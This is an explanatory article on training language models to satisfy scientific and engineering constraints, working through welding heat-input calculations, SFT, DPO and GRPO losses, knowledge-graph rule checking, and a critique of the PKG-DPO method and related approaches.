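# Training language models to respect scientific and engineering constraints

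## What is a domain constraint, and why does ordinary training miss it?

A domain constraint is a rule from science or engineering that a technical output must satisfy, such as a conservation law, a safe operating range or a limit in a design code. Language models now write welding advice, laboratory protocols and simulation files, and some of what they write is fluent but breaks these rules. Researchers try to make such violations less likely by changing what a model trains on or what the training rewards. This young field borrows its training methods from general work on fitting language models to human preferences. One of its central ideas comes from scientific computing, where researchers were writing equations into the training of neural networks by 2017.

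Welding gives a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model recommends TIG welding (tungsten inert gas, an arc from an electrode that does not melt) at 150 amperes and 12 volts, with the torch moving at 2 millimetres per second, and states that the heat input will be 1,200 joules per millimetre. Heat input is the energy that reaches the metal for each millimetre of weld. It affects how quickly the joint cools and how far the heat alters the metal beside it. The formula is

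$$H = \frac{I \times V \times \eta}{v}$$

where $I$ is the current, $V$ the voltage, $\eta$ the efficiency (the fraction of the arc's energy that enters the workpiece) and $v$ the travel speed. The arc draws 150 × 12 = 1,800 watts. At an efficiency of 0.7, 1,260 watts reach the metal, and dividing by 2 mm/s gives 630 J/mm. The model's figure is nearly double.

The efficiency of 0.7 is an assumption, and practice varies. TWI's *What is the difference between heat input and arc energy?*, a reference page from a British welding research organisation, gives 0.6 for TIG and 0.8 for MIG (metal inert gas, which feeds a melting wire), so the same settings yield 540 or 720 J/mm. Some American codes use "heat input" to mean arc energy, the figure before efficiency is applied, which here is 900 J/mm. No convention yields 1,200 J/mm, because that would require an efficiency of 1.33, with more energy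 entering the joint than the arc supplied.

Current models often make mistakes of this sort. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 220 requests for input files to MOOSE, a program that solves equations of heat, flow and stress on a mesh. Of the files that ran, 41 to 60% encoded a different problem from the one in the expert reference. These errors usually affected the result. In a subset that the team solved, 56 of 63 comparable violating files missed the reference solution by more than 1%, against 6 of 48 files that passed every check. Among newer models, the share of wrong files ranged from 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 68% for GPT-6 Sol, both with their reasoning effort set to none. In mechanical engineering, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that the eight best open-weight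 models failed to produce a running simulation in 9.9% of tasks and produced a running but physically wrong one in 17.1%. But in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), a pair of agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, one writing models of how a material responds to load and the other inspecting them, reached 95% adherence to the physical constraints.

### Kinds of constraint

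Constraints are binding for different reasons, and the reason determines what is needed to check them. Several of the examples below are listed in *PKG-DPO* (Kulkarni, Sawa and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that adds a store of welding rules to preference training.

| Kind | Welding example | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Universal law | Efficiency cannot exceed 1; no temperature lies below −273.15 °C | A fixed bound |
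| Safe range | TIG current lies between 5 and 500 A | The range for that process |
| Relation between quantities | Heat input equals current × voltage × efficiency ÷ travel speed | All the quantities, in known units |
| Design-code clause | Heat input stays within the range qualified for the procedure | The clause, the procedure and the code's definitions |
| Logical dependency | TIG welding of aluminium requires alternating current | The facts that the rule joins |

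A current of 510 amperes is physically possible but falls outside the range that somebody set for a process. Code clauses depend even more on human definitions. The Australian Welding Institute's *Travel speed and heat input calculator* describes a procedure that caps heat input at 2.0 kJ/mm. If a welder records an arc energy of 2.2 kJ/mm as heat input, the record shows a breach, even though at an efficiency of 0.8 the joint received 1.76 kJ/mm and complied. A program that compares the recorded number with the limit makes the same mistake unless it also determines which quantity the number represents.

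Constraints also differ in strictness. *CODS* (2025), a theoretical model of computational design, makes the usual distinction between hard constraints, which must hold, and soft ones, which express preferences that the designer can adjust. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that treats safety as a hard constraint up to the code minimum and a soft one above it. If a design violates the code, the system returns it to the model for repair, along with the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess. Once the design passes, the system scores it on four dimensions, including safety and economy. If the safety score is below 75, the model may not shrink a section or downgrade the material, and when safety and economy are both low, safety takes priority.

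Engineering questions usually involve more than one constraint. For example, an answer about welding can satisfy the heat-input formula but specify a joint that no welder can reach with a torch. *EngIntervene* (2026), a benchmark covering seven engineering fields, has 660 questions with 2,131 constraint labels, or about 3.2 per question. Function or performance constraints appear in 80.8% of the questions, safety or reliability constraints in 58.9%, and cost constraints in 10.8%.

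A checker decides whether an output satisfies a constraint. It can be a program, a simulator, a database query or another model acting as judge. Programs work well for bounds, ranges and formulas if they can extract the numbers and units from the prose. *PhysDox* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biomedical sensing protocols, describes a model that recommends sampling a muscle signal at 500 Hz to save power, although the signal has components up to 500 Hz. The sampling theorem requires a rate of more than twice the highest frequency, so one line of code can catch the error. Whole designs are harder to check because many different answers are correct. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many controllers can hold a stirred tank at its set temperature, so its benchmark simulates each proposed design instead of comparing it with a reference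 answer. However, a simulator solves whatever problem its input file contains, even if it is the wrong one. Song and colleagues therefore wrote a program that reads the equations from a MOOSE input file without running it. The program flagged 1,286 of 1,313 deliberately altered files and accepted none of the remaining 27. It also passed all 962 rewritten files that left the physics unchanged.

Other constraints are hard to check with code. Liu and colleagues gave models a report from a rule-based checker but warned that noise floors, temperature limits and response delays often need a person to weigh the context. Rating severity also takes judgement. Their annotators sorted protocols into valid, minor issue and fatal violation; two annotators agreed on 91.4% of them, and a senior expert settled the rest. In a separate comparison, human experts caught at least 92.6% of the fatal violations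 in each of twelve constraint types. Models trailed them by 24.2 percentage points on the six most explicit types and by 49.6 on the six most implicit, which include some of the constraints that are hardest to program, such as noise floors and temperature ranges.

### What ordinary training optimizes

After a model has learned to predict large amounts of general text, developers usually begin its further training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

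$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's next token. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities. If the example states 1,200 J/mm, training makes 1,200 more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's language model for mathematics, writes several training methods in one common form and finds that SFT gives every example answer the same weight, 1, whatever its quality. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that a model trained to imitate internet text tends to imitate its falsehoods too.

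Careful selection of examples reduces the copying, but the loss still measures only token prediction and does not account for physical consequences. In a 300-token answer, the heat-input figure may take up two or three tokens, and a wrong figure can add no more to the loss than an unexpected adjective. The loss also does not rise with the size of the physical error.

Preference training uses comparisons. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on such pairs with the loss

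$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\, g(y_w) - g(y_l) \,] \big) \Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.
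- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The quantity $g(y)$ is positive if the answer $y$ has become more probable since the start of training and negative if it has become less probable. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most.

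Suppose the preferred answer is five well-organised paragraphs that give 1,200 J/mm, and the rejected answer is a terse line that gives 630 J/mm. On the first step the model equals its reference, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is −log(½), about 0.69. The update then moves probability toward the answer with the impossible number. The formula would be the same if the two figures were swapped, because nothing in it depends on physics. A conflict pair is a pair like this one, in which the preferred answer satisfies the constraint less well than the rejected answer.

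Studies of human ratings suggest that annotators do choose this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 model outputs and another to rate overall quality. Factual errors lowered the ratings, but far less than refusals to answer did. In a second experiment, they instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful annotation. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) found that people chose a falsehood over an uninformative truth in 273 of 400 surveys, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises further studies in which ratings favoured long, assertive and agreeable answers. Hosking and colleagues used news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and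 a welding engineer would surely do better at judging answers about heat input. But few people who compare chatbot answers check the arithmetic, so conflict pairs still enter the data.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a reinforcement-learning method: the model writes its own answers and a score steers the update. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers (64 in that paper). A reward function gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$, and the method computes the answer's advantage,

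$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and keeps the model near a reference model.

In GRPO, four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 have advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the reward measures polish and all four answers violate the constraint, GRPO still reinforces the most polished violation, because the advantage only compares an answer with the others in its group. However, GRPO's reward can come from any source, including a checker, whereas the standard forms of SFT and DPO can use a checker only to prepare the data.

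### Why a penalty does not transfer directly to text

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty to the loss when an output breaks the rule. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, trained networks to predict a physical field, such as the velocity $u(t,x)$ of a fluid at time $t$ and position $x$. In one example, the field obeys Burgers' equation, $u_t + u u_x - (0.01/\pi) u_{xx} = 0$, where subscripts denote derivatives. They squared the left-hand side, averaged it over many points, and added it to the ordinary prediction error. With only 100 data points, the network came within 0.07% of the exact solution. In language generation, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction*, searched for probable sentences that met hard and soft rules, without training the model. Distributional control,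 which Korbak's thesis examines, specifies the distribution that a model's outputs should follow and trains the model toward it. Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023), in *GLUECons*, collected nine language and vision tasks with constraints in logical form. They observed that training under such rules usually needs a differentiable measure of violation and still cannot guarantee compliant output.

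Sampled text, unlike a velocity field, does not change smoothly with a model's weights. A physics-informed network outputs a number that does, so the derivative of the violation shows how to adjust each weight to reduce it. A language model outputs probabilities, and a sampler then draws one token. If a small change in the weights lowers the probability of "1,200" from 0.30 to 0.299, the sampled text almost always stays the same, and so does the checker's result. The derivative through the sampled text is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the result can jump abruptly where one token replaces another. Rafailov and colleagues give this discreteness as the reason developers typically use reinforcement learning.

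What does change smoothly is the average violation over all the answers that the model might give. If $V(y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, then

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[V(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[V(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase in terms of the weights. The right-hand side never differentiates the checker. Training can sample answers, check them and use the verdicts as weights. The cost is a noisy and much poorer signal: it establishes that an answer failed, but not that the efficiency was too high or the travel speed wrong.

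For an answer already stored in a data set, the penalty $V(y)$ is a constant. Adding it to the loss raises the reported loss but doesn't change the gradient, so the trained model is the same. The penalty affects training only if it multiplies or shifts a term that contains the model's own probabilities, or if it changes which answers the model trains on.

### Storing the rules in a knowledge graph

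Any of these routes needs the rules in a form that a machine can query. A common choice is a knowledge graph, a store of facts as entities joined by named relations. Each fact is a triple of entity, relation, entity. The first four triples here follow examples from Kulkarni and colleagues, and the last two come from the heat-input formula and basic metallurgy:

- aluminium welding, *requires*, alternating current
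- proper cleaning, *prevents*, porosity (gas pockets in the weld)
- high travel speed, *is incompatible with*, thick sections
- TIG current, *has range*, 5 to 500 A
- higher current, *causes*, higher heat input
- higher heat input, *causes*, a wider heat-affected zone (the metal that did not melt but whose structure the heat changed)

A hop is one step along a relation. Finding out how a higher current affects the metal beside the weld is a two-hop question, because a program has to follow the last two triples in turn. To check a recommendation of direct current for aluminium, the program looks up the first triple and finds a conflict. Triples are less suited to formulas. They can record that current raises heat input, but computing the heat input of 630 J/mm takes an equation and code to evaluate it.

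A rule stored as a triple can also easily lose its conditions. The aluminium rule describes ordinary TIG practice, but MIG welding of aluminium normally runs on direct current, so a graph that doesn't limit the rule to TIG will flag correct MIG advice as a violation. A missed violation is harder to notice, because a query returns no conflict both when the answer is sound and when nobody entered the rule.

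## How does a knowledge graph of physical rules enter preference training?

In PKG-DPO, a program scores each answer against a graph of welding rules, and training combines this score with the DPO loss. Kulkarni and colleagues at the toolmaker Milwaukee Tool published the method in August 2025. Their model's answers broke far fewer rules than those of a model trained with plain DPO. But the loss printed in the paper can't explain the improvement, because its graph terms never change the model's weights. Some other part of the procedure must have caused it, and the paper doesn't specify which.

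The base model is Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. It is trained on roughly 10,000 preference pairs about welding. An inventory lists 10,250 entries in eight categories, the largest on process principles (2,010) and the smallest on procedures and codes (500).

### From a welding rule to a score

The graph holds 156 entities, 423 relations and 15 formal constraints. The constraints cover what relations express badly, such as numerical ranges. The graph is small for its subject, because the data set covers at least a dozen welding processes, from stick welding to ultrasonic welding. If the processes share no entities, the graph has at most 13 entities per process on average.

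The graph is also sparse. Its 156 entities form 24,180 ordered pairs, and its 423 relations can directly join fewer than 2% of them, so most questions about how one thing affects another need a path of several hops. The reasoning engine finds paths by breadth-first search. For example, finding how a higher current affects the metal beside the weld takes two hops. The search starts at "higher current" and lists every entity one hop away, including "higher heat input". It then lists every entity one hop from those, including "a wider heat-affected zone". Because it finishes each distance before starting the next, the first path it finds between two entities is also the shortest.

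Each entity has an average of 2.7 outgoing relations, so a search finds roughly 3 one-hop paths, 7 two-hop paths and 20 three-hop paths. Many of these are irrelevant or wrong for the job, and the engine prunes those that conflict with a constraint. For example, a faster travel speed lowers the heat input, so a search for ways to reduce heat will reach "high travel speed". If the question concerns thick plate, the rule that high travel speed is incompatible with thick sections should remove that path.

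In the next step, numerical validation, the program compares the quantities in the answer with the stored limits. If an answer gives a heat input without the travel speed, the program cannot check the figure, and the designer has to decide whether that counts as a pass, a failure or neither.

All of this depends on recognising the entities. Welders often write "DCEN" for direct current with the electrode negative. If the graph stores only "direct current", without "DCEN" as a synonym, the search will find no matching entity and the answer won't be checked against the aluminium rule.

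### What the preference pairs teach

The three sample pairs in the paper suggest that plain DPO on the welding data already teaches the model to give more numbers, which is useful if the numbers are right. The samples concern shielding gas, residual stress and laser power density. The preferred answers score 18, 19 and 20 out of 20, and the rejected ones 11, 9 and 8. In each pair the preferred answer is long and full of figures, while the rejected one is short and vague but breaks no obvious rule. Quantitative detail is also among the stated reasons for the preferences.

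The preferred answer in the laser example contains an error. It states that the depth of the keyhole (the vapour-filled cavity that the beam drills into the metal) grows with the square root of power density. It then raises the power density fourfold, from 5 × 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁷ W/cm², and gives a depth that rises from 2 to 8 mm. By its own formula, the depth should only double, to 4 mm.

The same answer attributes the open keyhole to radiation pressure of 0.1 to 1.0 MPa. Absorbed light of intensity $I$ exerts a pressure of $I/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. At 2 × 10⁷ W/cm², that is about 670 Pa, at least 150 times less than the answer claims. The pressure that holds a keyhole open comes mainly from metal vapour.

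This answer gets full marks on all five of the paper's criteria, so DPO would make the model more likely to produce it. Checking it against a knowledge graph would reveal a problem only if someone had entered the relevant equations.

### The objective, with one answer scored by hand

PKG-DPO's objective is a weighted sum of two losses. In simplified notation,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_D\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_G\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\, w_1 V(y) + w_2 (1 - C(y)) + w_3 (1 - P(y)) \,\big]$$

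- $V(y)$ is the violation penalty for answer $y$.
- $C(y)$ is entity coverage, the share of the relevant graph entities that the answer mentions.
- $P(y)$ is path confidence, which measures how reliable the relations behind the answer's claims are.
- $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_G$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights.

The graph loss is low when an answer breaks no rules, mentions the relevant entities and makes claims that the graph supports.

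Suppose a user asks how to weld aluminium, and the model answers, "Clean the aluminium first to prevent porosity, then TIG-weld it on direct current at 180 A." Two rules apply. The amperage is within its allowed range, but TIG welding of aluminium requires alternating current, so the answer breaks one rule and $V$ is 0.5. Let the relevant entities be aluminium welding, alternating current, cleaning, porosity and TIG current. The answer mentions four of the five, so $C$ is 0.8. Its claim that cleaning prevents porosity matches a one-hop path in the graph, which might have a confidence of 0.9. The paper doesn't report its weights, but with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ all set to 1, the graph loss is 0.5 + (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.9) = 0.8.

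Two other answers show how much depends on the weights. One replaces "direct" with "alternating" and is otherwise the same. The other, "Choose settings that suit aluminium", is vague. It mentions one entity and makes no claim that the graph can support.

| Answer | $V$ | $C$ | $P$ | Graph loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct current, 180 A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Alternating current, 180 A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
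| "Choose settings that suit aluminium" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

The correct answer scores highest, but the vague answer, which breaks no rule, scores lower than the one that recommends the wrong kind of current. In this example, that order reverses only if $w_1$ exceeds 3. If the program instead gave full confidence to answers that make no claims, the vague answer would score 0.8 and only tie with the wrong one. Without the coverage and confidence terms, a model could avoid all violations by writing nothing specific. But these terms can outweigh the penalty, and a reader cannot tell whether they did without knowing the weights.

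### Why the printed graph loss cannot train the model

As printed, the formula averages the graph loss over $\mathcal{D}$, the fixed set of stored answers. Since the score of a stored answer is a constant, its gradient is zero. Writing $h(y)$ for the whole expression in square brackets, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \lambda_D \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_G \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[h(y)] = \lambda_D \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0$$

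The graph therefore drops out of training, leaving only the DPO loss multiplied by the constant $\lambda_D$. With plain gradient descent, a $\lambda_D$ of 0.7 has the same effect as a learning rate 30% lower. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, this effect nearly vanishes because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

A developer could easily miss the problem. Suppose the direct-current answer is preferred over the vague line, both $\lambda$ weights are 1, and the preferred answer is the one scored. At the start, the DPO loss is 0.69 and the graph loss is 0.80, for a total of 1.49. Training raises the probability of the direct-current answer, and the DPO loss falls to, say, 0.40. The total is now 1.20, which would look like progress on a chart of the total loss, but the graph loss is still 0.80 and the model has become more likely to recommend direct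 current.

The DPO gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues derive, shows where an outside score could act. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\; \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_l) - g(y_w)\,]\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor with $\sigma$ scales this pair's update and is 0.5 for every pair at the first step. A graph score changes training if it multiplies this expression or enters the $\sigma$ factor.

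### How the graph could affect training

The most faithful fix is to average the graph loss over the model's own answers. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026), a study of constraint drift, defines constraint risk this way, as the expected cost of the model's outputs.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows how this differs from scoring stored answers. The model answers "direct current" with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and "alternating current" otherwise, and the penalty is 1 for direct current and 0 for alternating. The expected penalty is therefore $p$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.4, the derivative is 0.24, so one gradient step of size 1 lowers $\theta$ by 0.24 and $p$ to about 0.34. For a stored answer that recommends direct current, the penalty is 1 regardless of $\theta$, so the derivative is zero.

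For real text, the training program estimates this derivative by policy gradient, which multiplies each sampled answer's graph score by the gradient of its log-probability. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model's explanations and behaviour to agree, uses the same method for its non-differentiable loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) draws the same distinction between SFT, whose gradient averages over expert answers in a data set, and reinforcement learning, whose gradient averages over answers drawn from the model. This fix takes more computation than ordinary DPO because the model must write new answers throughout training and the engine must score each one.

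Weighting the pairs is cheaper because it works on stored data. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, do this for models that generate video. Each of their preference pairs favours the video that obeys physical laws better, but in 51.5% of the pairs the favoured video matches the user's prompt less well. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by

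$$W(\Delta S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta S \geq 0 \\ \exp(\Delta S / \tau) & \text{if } \Delta S < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the preferred video's prompt-matching score minus the rejected one's, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With their choice of 0.02 for $\tau$, a difference of −0.02 leaves a weight of 0.37 and a difference of −0.10 leaves 0.007. Training also starts with only the pairs where both signals agree and brings in the others later.

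With this method, Meng and colleagues raised the score on VBench, a general video benchmark, by 1.13 points to 84.13, and increased physical plausibility on VideoPhy-2 by up to a factor of two. So an outside score can change what DPO learns without an added loss term.

For welding, $S$ would be a graph score on which higher is better. Any fault in that score carries over to the method. For example, with equal weights in the graph loss, the direct-current answer scores higher than the vague one, so $\Delta S$ is positive and the pair keeps its full weight. Even when the score correctly reveals a conflict, the small remaining weight still trains the model toward the worse answer, though less strongly.

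A graph score could also change the margin by which DPO trains the model to favor the preferred answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset inside the $\sigma$ of the loss, and the offset grows with the difference between the two answers' scores. An offset of 1 would raise the gradient weight at the first step from 0.5 to 0.73.

The rules can also determine the preference pairs, which leaves the loss unchanged. *Spatial-Agent* (2026), which trains a model to plan geographical analyses, uses ordinary DPO on pairs where every preferred plan meets five constraints and every rejected plan breaks at least one. PKG-DPO may have done something similar. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their engine as a way to improve discrimination between physically consistent and inconsistent responses, which would fit labeling or filtering pairs,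 but would fit weighting or a reward on sampled answers equally well. The paper does not specify which of these, if any, the training code used.

### Results

The main results are the violation rates of five models:

| Method | Violation rate | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.4% | |
| DPO with rule checking | 18.2% | 5.2 points |
| PC-DPO | 19.8% | 3.6 points |
| KG-DPO | 7.6% | 15.8 points |
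| PKG-DPO | 6.3% | 17.1 points |

KG-DPO is preference training with a knowledge graph but without PKG-DPO's physics constraints, and PC-DPO appears to use physics constraints without the graph. KG-DPO achieves about 92% of the drop in violations from 23.4% to 6.3%. The abstract leads with a relative figure, 17% fewer violations than KG-DPO, but the absolute difference is 1.3 percentage points, or about one answer in 77. The paper does not report the size of the test set, so readers can't tell whether this difference exceeds chance.

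KG-DPO also does better on some measures. It covers more of the graph, and its critical violation rate is 1.2%, against 1.4% for PKG-DPO. The relative difference in critical violations is again about 17%, this time in KG-DPO's favour. Critical violations make up 16% of KG-DPO's violations and 22% of PKG-DPO's. With rates this low, a handful of answers could account for the gap, so it is weak evidence that the physics constraints do harm. But it doesn't support the idea that they prevent the most dangerous errors, which would be the main reason to add them. PKG-DPO's lower coverage could be a side effect of pruning, since discarding more paths may leave fewer entities for an answer to match.

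The remaining results favour PKG-DPO. Kulkarni and colleagues report a Physics Score 11% higher than KG-DPO's. In their comparison of reasoning accuracy, they report 12% higher accuracy of relevant parameters and 7% higher "quality alignment". They prompt a language model to judge answers partly on technical detail, so a model that writes more numbers has an advantage on that criterion whether or not the numbers are correct.

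The paper does not specify how KG-DPO or PC-DPO were built, so it is hard to say what the comparison with KG-DPO isolates. For PC-DPO it cites *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), which studies how the order of two answers sways a model that judges them and contains no method for training under physical constraints. The reference for KG-DPO does not describe such a baseline either. If KG-DPO differs from PKG-DPO in its data or settings as well as its constraints, the 1.3 points do not measure what the constraints add.

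The 15.8-point gap between DPO and KG-DPO is also puzzling given the printed loss. If all five models had trained on the same pairs and the graph terms were as printed, DPO, KG-DPO and PKG-DPO would have ended up nearly identical. A gap that large implies that the graph had an effect somewhere. A training run with the same pairs and code but with $\lambda_G$ set to zero could narrow down where. If the violation rate stayed near 6%, the improvement would come from the pairs or from something that happens after training.

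The paper lists about 15% more latency among the method's limits. Latency usually means the time a user waits for an answer, which a term in the training loss would not increase, because the finished model has the same size and runs in the same way. If the figure refers to this waiting time, the engine probably also uses the graph while the model is answering. Some of the benefit could then come from looking up rules rather than from training, and it would disappear if somebody deployed the model without the graph.

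The paper presents the framework as broadly applicable to physics-driven fields, but all its reported results concern metal joining. It also reports no general preference score, so it is unclear whether the model became less helpful or less clear as its violations fell.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of PKG-DPO as of early December 2026. Recent work on welding takes a different approach. *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models* (Abell and Shao, 2026) studies the combinations of current and time that produce an acceptable spot weld. Its models choose the settings for a trial weld, receive the result from a virtual laboratory built on published data, and choose the next trial. The trials establish the limits, so nobody has to enter them in a graph beforehand. This suits process windows, which engineers have to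 find again whenever the material or equipment changes.

*PDE-Agents* (2026) addresses lookup more directly, describing language-model agents that set up physical simulations and can consult a knowledge graph as they work, with no preference training. On 50 tasks, the average physics score was 0.853 without the graph, 0.846 with the graph in an ordinary mode, and 0.933 with the same graph in a "smart" mode. The ordinary mode scored lower partly because 6% of its runs failed, while all runs succeeded in the other two conditions. The benefit was concentrated in ten tasks with novel materials. On these tasks, a score for correct material properties, weighted toward those that affect the result most, was 0.21 without the graph and 1.00 in the smart mode's successful runs. For well-known materials, all three conditions scored close to 1. A graph can thus make a large difference without any training,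 mainly where the model lacks the facts. A test of PKG-DPO would therefore also need a baseline in which an ordinary DPO model consults the same graph while it answers.

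## How else can a rule change the training pairs or the loss?

Kulkarni and colleagues do not specify where PKG-DPO's graph acts during training, but this is explicit in other methods. Some use a rule to choose which of two answers training should favour. Others use a rule to set how strongly each pair changes the model, or as a limit that the trained model has to meet.

### Rules that label the pairs

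*Knowledgeable Preference Alignment for LLMs in Domain-specific Question Answering* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowPAT, an early method that ranks a model's answers by the facts the model was given, without checking the answers themselves. It trains the model to answer customers' questions about cloud-computing products. A search program retrieves facts from a knowledge graph by similarity of meaning, which can produce false matches, such as retrieving the fact that MAC is a brand of lipstick for a question about a device's MAC address. The model writes one answer with the best-matching facts, one with no facts, and one with the next-best matches. Training ranks them in that order, below a human expert's answer. The answer written with the next-best matches ranks last because those matches often misled the model in the team's tests.

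The base model was Atom-7B, a Chinese version of Llama 2, and the data were 8,909 questions about cloud products and 2,132 about urology. On the cloud questions, KnowPAT scored 11.1 on BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words an answer shares with the expert's. DPO scored 7.8 and SFT 6.1. When the team left out the ranking by facts, KnowPAT's score on the single-word version of BLEU fell from 22.6 to 16.1. On a general Chinese benchmark, the trained model's medical score dropped noticeably, while its scores in history, politics and economics held or rose slightly.

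None of these figures is a violation rate, and one wrong number would barely lower a BLEU score. The labels can also miss errors, because an answer written with good facts outranks the others even if it misuses those facts.

*Enhancing Safe and Controllable Protein Generation via Knowledge Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for steering models that write protein sequences away from harmful proteins, such as ones that would help a virus spread. The method prunes a graph of safety knowledge to identify preferred sequences, then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The trained model was less likely to produce hazardous sequences, and its proteins remained highly functional.

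A checker that reads the answer itself gives more direct labels. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints*, built all their preference data this way. Their model writes a melody as a list of syllables, each with a pitch and a duration in milliseconds, so a short program can check five rules:

- The output has the required format.
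- Its syllables match the lyrics.
- The share of neighbouring notes with the same pitch stays below a threshold.
- Each note's duration lies within a set range, with a separate, longer range for the last note.
- Every pitch lies within an ordinary singer's range, for example C4 to C6.

The last two are safe ranges, like the range for welding current. The base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first went through SFT on about 1.3 million lines of lyrics with melodies. It then generated several melodies for each of 20,000 new lyrics. If at least one melody for a lyric passed and at least one failed, one of each formed a preference pair.

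Pairs of this kind are scarce where the model is weakest. If each of $k$ melodies passes with probability $p$, a lyric yields a pair with probability $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. For four melodies, this is 88% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 34% when $p$ is 0.1. About 10% of the data came from lyrics for which every melody failed. The team used that data in a second stage with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single answers marked good or bad.

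The loss printed for this second stage has the wrong sign. It is the average of $\log(1 - \sigma(\beta\, g(y)))$ over the failed melodies, where $g(y)$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model. This average falls as a failed melody becomes more probable, so minimising it would train the model to break the rules. The code presumably has the correct sign, because KTO reduced violations.

On held-out lyrics, the SFT model most often broke the rules on duration and range. DPO and KTO each reduced violations, and using one after the other reduced them most in all five categories. The paper shows the counts only in a chart and states no rates. On Chinese lyrics, the similarity of the pitch distribution to that of human melodies rose from 27.0% after SFT to 30.8% with DPO and 33.9% with both stages. Ten listeners with musical backgrounds gave the final model 3.42 out of 5, against 3.50 for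 human melodies and 3.26 for the best earlier system. They did not rate the SFT model, so these ratings can't show how much the rules contributed. A tune that alternates between two notes for a whole line would pass the repetition rule.

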